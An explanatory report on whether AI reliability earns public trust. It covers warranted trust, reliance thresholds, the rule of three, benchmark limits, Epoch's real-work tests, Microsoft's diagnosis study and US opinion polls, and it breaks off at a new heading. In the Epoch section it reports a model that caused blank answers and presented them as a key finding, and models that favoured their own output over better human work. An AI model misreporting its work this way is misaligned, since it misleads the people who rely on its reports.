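# Does Demonstrated Reliability Earn AI Systems Public Trust, and Is That Trust Warranted?

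## Why trust and trustworthiness can come apart

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of ordinary people to depend on AI systems that could let them down. Companies and governments usually want more of it. A system that performs well for a long time does not always earn that trust, though many of them assume it will. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) points out that even the most trustworthy system will not win over everybody, and that people often trust systems that do not deserve it. Psychologists, political scientists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied this gap between trust and trustworthiness, but mostly separately and with slightly different terms.

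### The basic terms

Dana, a roofer, checks a weather app each morning before deciding whether to strip the tiles off a house. If the app forecasts a dry day and it rains, water runs into somebody's bedroom and Dana pays for the ceiling. *Trust* is Dana's willingness to depend on the forecast despite that risk, and without risk there is no trust. In the 1995 model of trust in organisations that Visser and colleagues describe as a prominent basis for work on AI, people who are not vulnerable can cooperate without trust. A retired neighbour who opens the same app out of curiosity loses nothing if the forecast is wrong, and so has no occasion to trust or distrust it.

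Trust also has an object and a task. The political scientists Citrin and Stoker, in a 2018 review of survey research, express this as "A trusts B to do X". Dana may trust the app's forecast of rain before noon but not its forecast of wind next Thursday. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. If no other app gets a signal on site, Dana might rely on one she does not trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that a study observing only what people do with a system has not measured their trust in it.

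*Trustworthiness* means the qualities in the trusted party that make it reasonable to depend on them: competence, honesty and, for institutions, good intentions. The app's competence depends on how good its forecasts are. Honesty depends on the company behind it, which might publish its missed forecasts or hide them. *Reliability* is the measurable part of trustworthiness: how often a system does a stated task correctly or safely under stated conditions. Suppose the app's dry-day forecasts for Dana's town are right 90 times in 100. That figure applies only to dry-day forecasts in that town, and the rate might be far lower in the mountains.

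*Calibration* is the match between how much Dana trusts the app and how reliable it is. If she leaves the tarpaulin at home because she assumes the forecast is never wrong, she *over-trusts* it. If she loses a day's work whenever she sees a grey cloud, even though the app correctly forecasts no rain, she *under-trusts* it. Both mistakes cost money, but only over-trust exposes a ceiling to rain damage. Good calibration doesn't settle what she should do, because the right choice also depends on how much damage rain would cause. A roofer who knows that the forecast is wrong one time in ten may rely on it to open up a garden shed but still refuse to open up a library.

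Some philosophers would object to the weather app example. Nguyen writes in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that, on most accounts, only agents can be trusted, because trusting means crediting the other party with something like goodwill, which an app doesn't have. Nguyen argues that there is another kind of trust, in which a person stops questioning whether a thing will do its job. A climber trusts a rope in this way when she stops worrying about whether it will hold. People seem to treat the software they use every day in much the same way. The risk of over-trust is easy to see, because a climber who no longer questions the rope will be slow to notice that it has frayed.

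### Warranted trust

Calibration compares how much a person trusts a system with how trustworthy the system is, but it leaves out what caused the trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) addresses this cause. It uses the word "contract" for whatever a person trusts a system to do, and it calls a system trustworthy to a contract if the system is capable of keeping it. A person's trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is to imagine changing the system's ability to keep the contract while holding everything else fixed. If no such change could change the trust, the trust is unwarranted.

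Dana's colleague Luis uses the same app. Both correctly expect a dry forecast to hold about nine days in ten, so both are well calibrated. Dana got her figure from a notebook where she records each forecast and the actual weather. Luis likes the radar animation and would guess roughly nine in ten for any app that looked so professional. In spring the company switches to a cheaper forecasting model, and dry forecasts now hold only seven days in ten, but the animation stays the same. Dana records more misses and trusts the app less. Luis, who keeps no record, blames bad luck each time he gets soaked and still expects nine in ten.

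Before the company swapped the model, the two roofers would have reported the same level of trust in the app. Luis's trust matched the app's reliability by luck. If the company had never changed the model, the app would have stayed reliable, but his trust would still have been unwarranted. Jacovi and Miller explicitly accept that a person can have unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system and never be let down by it. The problem is that such trust doesn't fall when the system gets worse, which can happen overnight with software.

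Jacovi and Miller give the example of a well-funded developer, who can afford both a good model and an attractive interface. The two therefore tend to go together, although neither causes the other. Someone who trusts the model because of its interface is relying on a real correlation, but it is fragile evidence, because any developer who learns that people judge by the interface can pay for a good interface alone. Jacovi and Miller also cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy, and other work in which even data scientists were prone to unwarranted trust.

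Researchers often use "calibrated" and "warranted" interchangeably. Scharowski and colleagues do so when they summarise the definition, and Jacovi and Miller note the usage without objecting to it. But each can occur without the other. Luis had calibration without warrant. If Dana added ten points for optimism each time she tallied her notebook, she would have warrant without calibration, because her trust would rise and fall with the app's performance but always be too high. Philosophers also use "warranted" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses trust that is justified because some value will emerge from it. That is a reason to trust a teenager with the house keys, but not to trust a forecast.

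The causal definition has the advantage that, in principle, a researcher can run it as an experiment. Jacovi and Miller propose three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle.
3. Measure trust again.

The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted, so warrant comes in degrees. Before anyone uses this definition on a real system, it should require that trust would *fall* if trustworthiness fell. As worded, it counts any change in trust, even if a user's trust rose as the system got worse. The steps also need to include how long to wait before measuring again. Dana needed some weeks of misses, and with a system that fails once in ten thousand uses she might wait for years.

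Dana's trust can be warranted even if she doesn't understand atmospheric physics. Jacovi and Miller allow for trust that comes from seeing how a system reasons, but also for trust that comes from watching how it behaves, much as a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. For the second kind of trust to be warranted, both the system and the way of testing it have to be sound, and a notebook that covers only June is a poor test of forecasts for November. If Dana relied on a meteorologist's published scores instead of her notebook, her trust could still be warranted, as long as the meteorologist noticed the swap and reported it. Most people have to rely on someone else's tests for most AI systems. Their trust can follow reliability only as long as an *intermediary*, meaning a regulator, auditor, certifier, insurer or journalist, keeps checking the system on their behalf.

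### Well-placed trust as the aim

If trust can be unwarranted, it is strange to want more of it for its own sake. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) starts from the fact that trust never comes with guarantees. People need trust only when they lack proof, so they will sometimes misplace it. Her remedy is to place trust with good judgement, which includes refusing it when it isn't warranted.

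In the talk *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill (2013) said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." Her example was the people who gave their savings to Bernard Madoff, the American financier who stole the money. They trusted him too much. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, which requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. For example, she would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

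So nobody can "rebuild" public trust directly, since other people give it. An institution can only be trustworthy and supply evidence of it that people can use. O'Neill gives the example of a shop that lets her return socks without asking questions, which makes the shop vulnerable to its customers. A weather company would give Dana the same kind of evidence if it refunded a month's subscription each time it rained on a day forecast to be dry. She could understand this evidence without knowing anything about forecasting, and the refunds would cost the company more as its forecasts got worse.

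This programme is weakest where people cannot check for themselves. O'Neill holds that well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry, but she concedes that inquiry is sometimes beyond people. Anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting a day, but a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child has no such simple test. The parent has to rely on an adviser, and must then judge whether the adviser deserves trust. Checking medical or legal advice from an AI system is much more like judging the vaccine than checking the forecast.

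O'Neill is also suspicious of opinion polls. People tell pollsters they distrust the water companies but still drink tap water, even though they could boil it or buy bottled water. She admits that behaviour proves little where people can't opt out. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, she finds it puzzling that so many researchers study general attitudes of trust without considering whether that trust is well placed. She says such polls help those who want to influence the public but hardly help anyone decide whom to trust. She is right about the person deciding, but the attitudes can still matter to a government or developer, because citizens who express distrust may also vote on it or withhold their cooperation.

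### A dispute over falling trust

That worry lay behind a 1974 argument between two American political scientists, Arthur Miller and Jack Citrin. Since 1958, national surveys had asked people how much of the time they could trust the government in Washington to do what is right. Miller (1974) reported in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by Jack Citrin* that the share who did not answer "always" or "most of the time" rose from 22% in 1958 to 45% by the autumn of 1972. Both men accepted that trust had fallen but disagreed about why.

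Miller (1974), in *Political Issues and Trust in Government*, attributed distrust to policy. In surveys from 1964 to 1970, he found that distrust was associated with people's reactions to racial integration and the Vietnam War, and was higher at both ends of the political spectrum than in the middle. "Cynics of the left" wanted social change, "cynics of the right" wanted firmer social control, and neither group liked what the two parties offered. Citrin (1974), in *The Political Relevance of Trust in Government*, asked in reply whether the country needed a drastic restructuring of the regime or only new leaders. According to *The Partisan Trust Gap* (Sances, 2011), Citrin thought that some people gave cynical answers because cynicism was fashionable, some disliked whoever held office, and some were truly alienated. He could not say how many belonged to each group, but he showed that Democrats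 had trusted the government more under President Johnson and that Republicans trusted it more once President Nixon, a Republican, took office.

Neither Miller nor Citrin could settle the matter with the data he had. Miller conceded in a note that distrust might be causing the dissatisfaction with policy, or that something else might be causing both, and that telling these possibilities apart would take repeated interviews with the same people. Later evidence favours Citrin on one point, the depth of the feeling. At least by 2002, much of what looked like distrust was scepticism. *The Skeptical American* (Cook and Gronke, 2004) reports a telephone survey from that spring in which 54% of respondents answered the usual question by saying they could trust the government only some of the time or almost never. When the same people placed themselves on a scale from zero, for strong distrust, to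 ten, for strong trust, only 23% chose a number below five, and another 28% chose five, which stood for neither.

The dispute and the research after it suggest four possible drivers of public trust: performance, procedure, scandal and party. Citrin emphasised performance, expecting trust to return with a booming economy, whatever the government's programme. Procedure means whether officials give people a fair hearing and treat them with respect. Scandal was prominent as the two men wrote, because Watergate, the affair that forced Nixon from office, was unfolding. Party refers to changes in trust that depend on who holds power, as in the swing from Johnson to Nixon. Citrin and Stoker, who list policy separately, report that more than forty years of research has not settled how much each driver matters. Their relative weight affects whether trust is warranted, because trust that follows performance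 responds to something about the institution, while trust that follows party can jump on inauguration day even though most civil servants stay in their jobs. Part of that jump may still be a fair response to the new president's policies.

The analysis of an AI system starts with what people depend on it to do and how often it does it, then turns to how to measure their trust without misreading their answers. Next it covers what affects trust, in the order performance, procedure, scandal and political party, and then what people learn about reliability from using AI themselves. It then tests the whole method on driverless cars, which have both a safety record and a wary public. The choice of audits, labels, records and regulators comes last because it depends on knowing which factors affect trust.

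## Deciding what trust should follow, and establishing how reliable the system is

We can't say whether people trust AI as much as they should, because "AI" can refer to many things with different error rates. People may think of a chatbot that helps with homework, a program that screens loan applications, the companies that make them, or the government office that bought one. Jacovi and Miller therefore insist that anyone who discusses trust in an AI system must state the contract, including the setting. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on unusual ones, even though its job looks the same.

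### The object and the task

The table takes an imaginary tax chatbot and shows how the claim to check changes with the object of trust.

| Object of trust | A claim that evidence could support or refute | What would make the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|
| One model version | It answers questions about income tax correctly 95% of the time | A new version |
| A product | The chatbot passes doubtful cases to a human adviser | A different model under the same product name |
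| A company | The company publishes serious errors within a week | New owners or a bad year |
| A government's use of AI | An official checks every AI decision before the tax office sends a fine | Staff cuts |
| "AI" in general | None | Does not apply |

Evidence for one row rarely applies to another. A company that publishes its errors promptly may still sell an inaccurate chatbot. Attitudes to AI in general can still matter, since they may affect votes and laws. But there is no figure for the reliability of AI in general, so nobody can say whether those attitudes are too positive or too negative for how reliable it is.

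Trust in even a single model should depend on the task. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of model ability, with separate scores for some fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both models now have successors, but which of them deserved more trust depended on whether the task was mathematics or software engineering.

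A model's reliability depends on the conditions as well as the task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at the base difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Ordinary work also varies in difficulty but has no labeled levels, so a user who has seen the model succeed at easy cases may not notice a hard one.

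Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a system's properties and for people's perception of those properties. If a company announces that its assistant has become more trustworthy, the evidence could be a count of errors or a customer questionnaire, and a questionnaire cannot show that trust is well placed.

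### The reliance threshold

How reliable a system has to be depends on what a right answer gains and what a wrong one costs. Dana, the roofer with the weather app, earns $400 more by opening a roof on a dry day than by staying at home. If it rains, she loses $3,600. Call the gain B, the loss L, and the chance that the dry forecast is correct p. On average, relying on the forecast brings her

p × B − (1 − p) × L.

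Relying beats staying at home when this sum is greater than zero, which rearranges to

p > L / (B + L).

Dana's loss is nine times her gain, so her threshold is 9/10, or 90%. For a garden shed, where rain would do $100 of damage, the threshold is 20%. For a library with $400,000 of books under the roof, it is 99.9%.

The formula assumes that the alternative to relying on the system is worth nothing, but there is often a better alternative. Dana could judge the sky for herself, and if she is right more often than the app, with the same gains and losses, she should use her own judgement. If the app is right more often than she is but still less than 90% of the time, she should stay at home. Developers often advertise that their system outperforms a human, but that is enough reason to rely on it only for someone who has to follow one or the other.

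The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses go into the formula. A landlord who screens tenants with an AI system saves time on every application, while a wrongly rejected applicant bears most of the loss from an error. A landlord who counts only their own losses will set the threshold too low. A public body judging the same system should also count the applicant's loss, and might reach the opposite decision from the same accuracy figures.

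Finally, p is the chance of being right on this occasion, which can differ a lot from the average. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is right more often about some kinds of case than others. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it lets users rely on the model for the kinds of case it gets right more often. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

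### Scoring a public

Suppose two AI systems answer questions about welfare benefits. System A is right 95% of the time and system B 70%. Pollsters in two towns ask residents whether they would depend on each system, with these invented results:

| | Trust in A (95% correct) | Trust in B (70% correct) | Average trust | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 60 | 58 | 59 | 0.08 |
| Southtown | 70 | 45 | 57.5 | 1.0 |

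Average trust is nearly identical in the two towns, and slightly higher in Northtown. The slope, which is the difference in trust divided by the difference in accuracy, is 2/25, or 0.08, for Northtown and 25/25, or 1.0, for Southtown. System B makes six times as many errors as system A, but Northtown residents trust it only two points less, compared with 25 points less in Southtown.

Northtown's 60 is a percentage of people and system A's 95 is a percentage of answers, so the difference doesn't show that the town under-trusts the system by 35 points. Suppose that half the residents of each town would use the systems for small matters, with a threshold of 90%, and the other half would stake their rent on the answer, with a threshold of 99%. Then half should trust system A and nobody should trust system B, so the ideal scores would be 50 and 0, with a slope of 2, and even Southtown would be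 over-trusting both systems. Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no wouldn't make the comparison easier, because nobody knows how many errors a rating of 60 allows for.

So a slope of 1 has no special significance. Slopes are useful for comparing publics that answered the same question about the same systems, or one public before and after some change. A flat slope can be harmless. If both systems recommended films, for example, 70% might be good enough for everyone. A steep slope doesn't show that reliability caused the trust. Southtown may trust system A more because A's maker employs half the town, in which case that trust would fail the causal test of warrant and wouldn't drop if A got worse.

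When researchers can observe people's decisions as well as their attitudes, they can score those decisions in the same units as the stakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It then divides the shortfall into the part due to relying on the AI too often or too rarely and the part due to relying on it in the wrong cases.

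To see how the division works, suppose Dana's app marks 60 of every 100 dry forecasts "confident" and the other 40 "unsure". If 57 of the confident forecasts and 33 of the unsure ones are correct, the app is right 90 times in 100 overall. If one dry working day gains one unit, each soaking loses nine. The confident forecasts are then worth 57 − (3 × 9) = 30 units, and the unsure ones are worth 33 − (7 × 9) = −30 units.

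Luis relies on all 100 forecasts and breaks even. Dana relies only on the 60 marked as confident and gains 30 units. Their colleague Priya also relies on 60 forecasts, but she ignores the markings and picks her days at random, so on average she breaks even too. Luis relies on the app too often, while Priya relies on it on the wrong days. A study that only counted how often people relied on the app would give Priya and Dana the same rating. A general warning to be more careful might lead Luis to rely on the app less often without helping him choose the right days.

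However, this kind of score requires knowing the right answer to every case and agreeing on values for B and L. An experimenter can set all of these in a laboratory, but hardly anyone has them for a whole population, so opinion surveys remain the usual evidence about public trust.

### What a clean record proves

The scoring so far has taken the systems' accuracy as given, but evaluators have to establish it. Jacovi and Miller list three sources of evidence: expert opinion, records of actual use, and test sets, which are collections of cases with known answers. Records of use are the most realistic, but evaluators can't choose which cases they contain and may never learn the right answers. Evaluators can choose the cases in a test set, for example to check whether a system treats two ethnic groups equally, but those cases may differ greatly from the ones the system handles later.

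A spotless record proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose a system has handled n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, and the cases were independent of one another, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make the run less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate that survives therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

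Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, a system that has handled 300 cases without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in ten thousand takes 30,000 cases without a failure. These rates are upper limits, so the system may well be much more reliable than they suggest, but the record alone can't show it.

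*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known application of this reasoning. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers did. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

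One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Few developers of any AI system have a record as large as that of Waymo, the American driverless taxi company. Evaluators can get an answer much sooner by tracking more frequent events. For injuries, which in the same year numbered about 77 per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Evaluators then have to assume that a car that injures fewer people will also kill fewer, which is a plausible but separate claim.

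These calculations hold only if every failure is noticed, the test miles resemble future miles, and the system stays the same throughout testing. Software is unlikely to go unchanged for twelve and a half years.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

Driving is a single task, and experience of it is easy to measure in miles. But a general-purpose model, the kind behind most chatbots, may write a program, summarise a contract and advise on a rash within the same hour, and its maker may replace it before anyone has built up a record of its reliability.

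Sobel (2026), writing for Snorkel AI, a company that makes data for training and testing models, reports one such replacement in *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*. On 26 difficult coding tasks, the first-attempt success rate rose from 53% to 71% between two versions of Anthropic's model. A programmer who had learned when to trust the old version would trust the new one too little. But with only 26 tasks, sampling error alone could put the new version's success rate on similar work as much as 17 points above or below 71%.

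Users could manage with an uneven model if its weak spots were easy to remember. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls models "jagged" if they match experts at much computer work but fall well behind them in parts of it. He found that the gaps in Fable 5.2 were harder to describe because they no longer consisted of simple errors and made-up facts. This makes it harder for the public to learn where to be careful. People can follow advice to check a model's citations, but checking its judgement requires the expertise they came to the model for.

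Developers mostly answer questions about reliability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that benchmarks can mislead because many compare new models with old ones rather than with people, many contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed benchmarks in October 2026, it passed one, judged three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been published.

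More realistic tasks help, though perhaps less than hoped. OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark from real job tasks with hundreds of experts, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* uses it as an example of a carefully made test that is still a poor guide to whether AI can do a job. AI progress may be making the problem worse. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its latest results in November 2026. The title begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

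### Epoch AI's test on its own work

One response is to test models on actual work instead of benchmarks. Epoch AI did this with its own work in October 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

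The graders applied the standards they use for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. This figure doesn't measure reliability, because a piece of work can meet two thirds of its requirements and still be unusable. Hong and colleagues say that every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a person had submitted it. If the contract is "produce work that Epoch can publish without fixing it", the models' reliability was close to zero.

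Some of the failures would have been hard for an outsider to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted this competent-looking report would have learned something false about those models.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's own index of benchmarks, so a buyer using the index would have had no reason to expect the gap. Two of Anthropic's models matched the standard of an outside contractor when analysing a data centre, so whether they are good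 enough for that task depends on which standard the buyer needs. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let them grade themselves.

The study's tasks are realistic, but there are few of them. If a model fails all of 11 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 24%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Epoch AI, a single employer with particular tastes, also both set and graded the tasks. Before the October results, it had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, it will keep showing failure on the rest even as the share of the job that AI can do grows.

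### Microsoft's diagnosis study

By contrast, Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, had plenty of cases, each with a clear right answer, but no real patients. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the results and settle on a diagnosis. The hardest cases were a set of 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to the Korean report *“Better than a doctor”* (Park, 2026).

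| | Cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Emergency department cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors | 22% without reference materials, 36% with them | 47% |

With 304 cases, sampling error on the 83% is about four points either way, so luck can't explain the gap. But the doctors were generalists working alone. Hospitals normally send cases this difficult to specialists or teams, and Park notes that neither took part in the study. The 36% is a fair estimate of how a lone generalist with textbooks and a search engine would do on these cases, but not of how a hospital would do.

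If a wrong diagnosis does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the reliance threshold is 90%, and neither the system nor the generalist reaches it. The sensible course is then to order more tests or refer the patient, which is what usually happens. But when no specialist is available and treatment can't wait, the choice is between the system at 83% and the generalist at 36%, and the case for the system is very strong.

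The results also do not carry over directly to general practice. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, whereas most people who see a doctor about a cough have a cold. A system tuned to find rare diseases might diagnose them too often in these patients, and a test made up of difficult cases would not reveal this. The emergency cases are more typical, which partly answers this objection, but they were also simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish whether any patient would have been better off. Microsoft has arranged research with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

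The 83% depends partly on which model runs inside MAI-DxO. According to Syzov's (2026) Ukrainian report on the study, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and Microsoft's panel added a further gain. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital that bought MAI-DxO with a different model inside would get a system with the same name but a different and perhaps unknown accuracy. The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), invites trust in something much larger than a diagnostic panel tested on simulated cases.

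### Writing the claim down

Before measuring anyone's trust, an evaluator should write the reliability claim in a sentence or two. For the tax chatbot, it might be: "Version 4.2 answered 300 questions, drawn at random from those that taxpayers sent in last spring, and two advisers found no errors. The error rate on such questions is therefore probably below 1%." The evaluator should also state the threshold for the intended use and who bears the loss from errors. If two colleagues would look for different evidence after reading the claim, the object or the task is still too vague.

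A mistake in the claim should show up early in use if someone counts the errors. Suppose taxpayers find five errors in the chatbot's first 100 answers. A true error rate of 1% would produce at least five errors in only about one in 300 such batches. More likely by far, the test questions were easier than the real ones, or someone has changed the model since version 4.2. Until the evaluator finds out which, a fall in public trust would not show that the public has misunderstood the chatbot.

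## Measuring public trust in AI without misreading it

Once an evaluator has documented a system's reliability, the next task is to check whether public trust matches it. That usually means relying on surveys, whose results vary widely. Depending on the pollster, 21% or 50% of Americans trust information from AI. Much of the variation comes from the survey designers' choices of subject, wording, answer options and respondents, and from whether they ask about attitudes or behaviour.

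### Five surveys of American opinion

Roser (2026) compares five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. All five used *probability samples*, which are drawn at random from the population rather than made up of volunteers, and found more negative than positive views of AI. The table covers four of them, with figures from Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026). In the fifth, by Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

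| Pollster | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Middle answer | Negative answers per positive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% | 5.8 |
| Gallup | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% | 4.3 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 18% | 35% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm or more good in your day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | Not offered | 1.6 |

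Roser is right that pessimists outnumber optimists, but the ratio in the last column ranges from 1.6 to 5.8. If a journalist writes that pessimists lead by more than five to one, that figure reflects Pew's wording as much as public opinion.

Gallup offered a middle answer and got 9% positive, while Quinnipiac offered none and got 34%. The middle answer may not explain the whole gap, because Quinnipiac also asked about people's own daily lives, and that alone can raise the positive share. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 50% of voters called AI good for day-to-day life and only 37% called it good for society. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to ask random halves of the same sample the same question, with the middle answer for one half and without it for the other.

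Changes in wording can also disturb a trend. In 2021 Pew Research Center defined AI before asking about it and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it reports the results since then as one series. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. ChatGPT became famous between those two surveys, which may well explain the jump, but anyone using the series should check when the wording changed.

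### What the question names

A single number for "attitudes to AI" would hide large differences between areas of life. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas, people who expected a positive effect on medical research outnumbered those who expected a negative one by 41 percentage points. For privacy and data security, those who expected a negative effect led by 63 points.

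Naming a product in the question can also change the answers. The Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether "AI programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and they split almost evenly, 41% to 40%. That is an exception to Roser's pattern, though the poll was older and covered only voters. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that people who had just read an AI's answer agreed more readily that the answer was fair than that "I can trust this AI". This was sensible, since one fair answer is weak evidence that the next will be fair.

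The questions in the table are about concern, harm and impact, not trust, and people's answers to them can become more negative as AI gets more reliable. An accountant who believes that AI now does tax returns flawlessly would trust it with a return but still have good reason to worry about losing work.

### Asking about trust

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 21% said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which followed a poll the previous November, found that 50% had "a lot" of trust or "some" trust in such information. The different answer scales are a more likely explanation for the gap than a fall in trust over the winter, because Quinnipiac had already found 22% in April 2025. Someone with moderate trust picks "some trust" for NORC and counts as trusting, but picks "only some of the time" for Quinnipiac and counts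 as doubtful. Nearly half of Quinnipiac's respondents gave that answer.

"Only some of the time" may be the best-calibrated answer on the list, because a model's reliability varies so much from task to task.

Headlines can also distort survey results. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling company Morning Consult, announces that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI. That figure, 63%, combines the 27% who trust AI "a little" with the 36% who do not trust it at all. The share with no trust at all had risen from 27% nine months earlier. This rise is better evidence of falling trust than the headline, because Morning Consult offered respondents the same answers both times.

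Academic questionnaires can also mismeasure trust. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) built a ten-item trust scale and tested it on 934 adults. Three items have the form "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs." A person who distrusts AI because it never explains its outputs would strongly agree, and so score as more trusting. People with high overall scores used AI more often, but when the analysis separated the parts of the scale, high scores on these three items were associated with less use. The items are useful for learning what people want from AI, but designers should leave them out of the trust score.

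### Volunteers and careless answers

Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up for online panels. He cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a probability sample, 3% agreed.

Careless answering is one likely cause, and it distorts estimates of rare opinions the most. Suppose one respondent in ten clicks at random on a yes-or-no question. If the true share of "yes" is 50%, the poll will still show 50%, but if the true share is 3%, it will show nearly 8%.

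For widely held opinions, surveys of volunteers can produce results similar to those from a random sample. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports that 47% of its web panel expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 16% expected them to be positive. In Annenberg's probability sample, surveyed at about the same time, the figures were 42% and 17%. So an evaluator with a small budget can use volunteers to learn which way the public leans, but shouldn't base an argument on a striking answer given by, say, 4% of them.

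### What people do

Surveys of behaviour can also be misread. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll that Morning Consult conducted for the Network, a bipartisan forum whose gala sponsors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Only 16% of adults trusted AI "a lot" to give accurate information, yet about a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. The forum calls this contrast a paradox, but a person with little trust in AI can reasonably follow its pancake recipe unchecked, because a bad pancake does almost no harm. To find over-trust, the pollster would have to ask what each unchecked answer was about and how much harm an error would have done.

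The same press release also switches denominators. It reports that 33% of Americans check AI answers always or most of the time, then concludes that fewer than a third of *users* check consistently. But a third of Americans have never used a chatbot, so if the 33% refers to all adults, about half of users check consistently.

Self-reported use also depends on people's memories. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in early spring and again in summer 2026, and the share reporting almost daily use of AI fell from 22% to 16%. Some may have cut back, but they may also have counted differently the second time. Companies' usage logs would settle the question, but few outsiders can see them.

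### Measures that move apart

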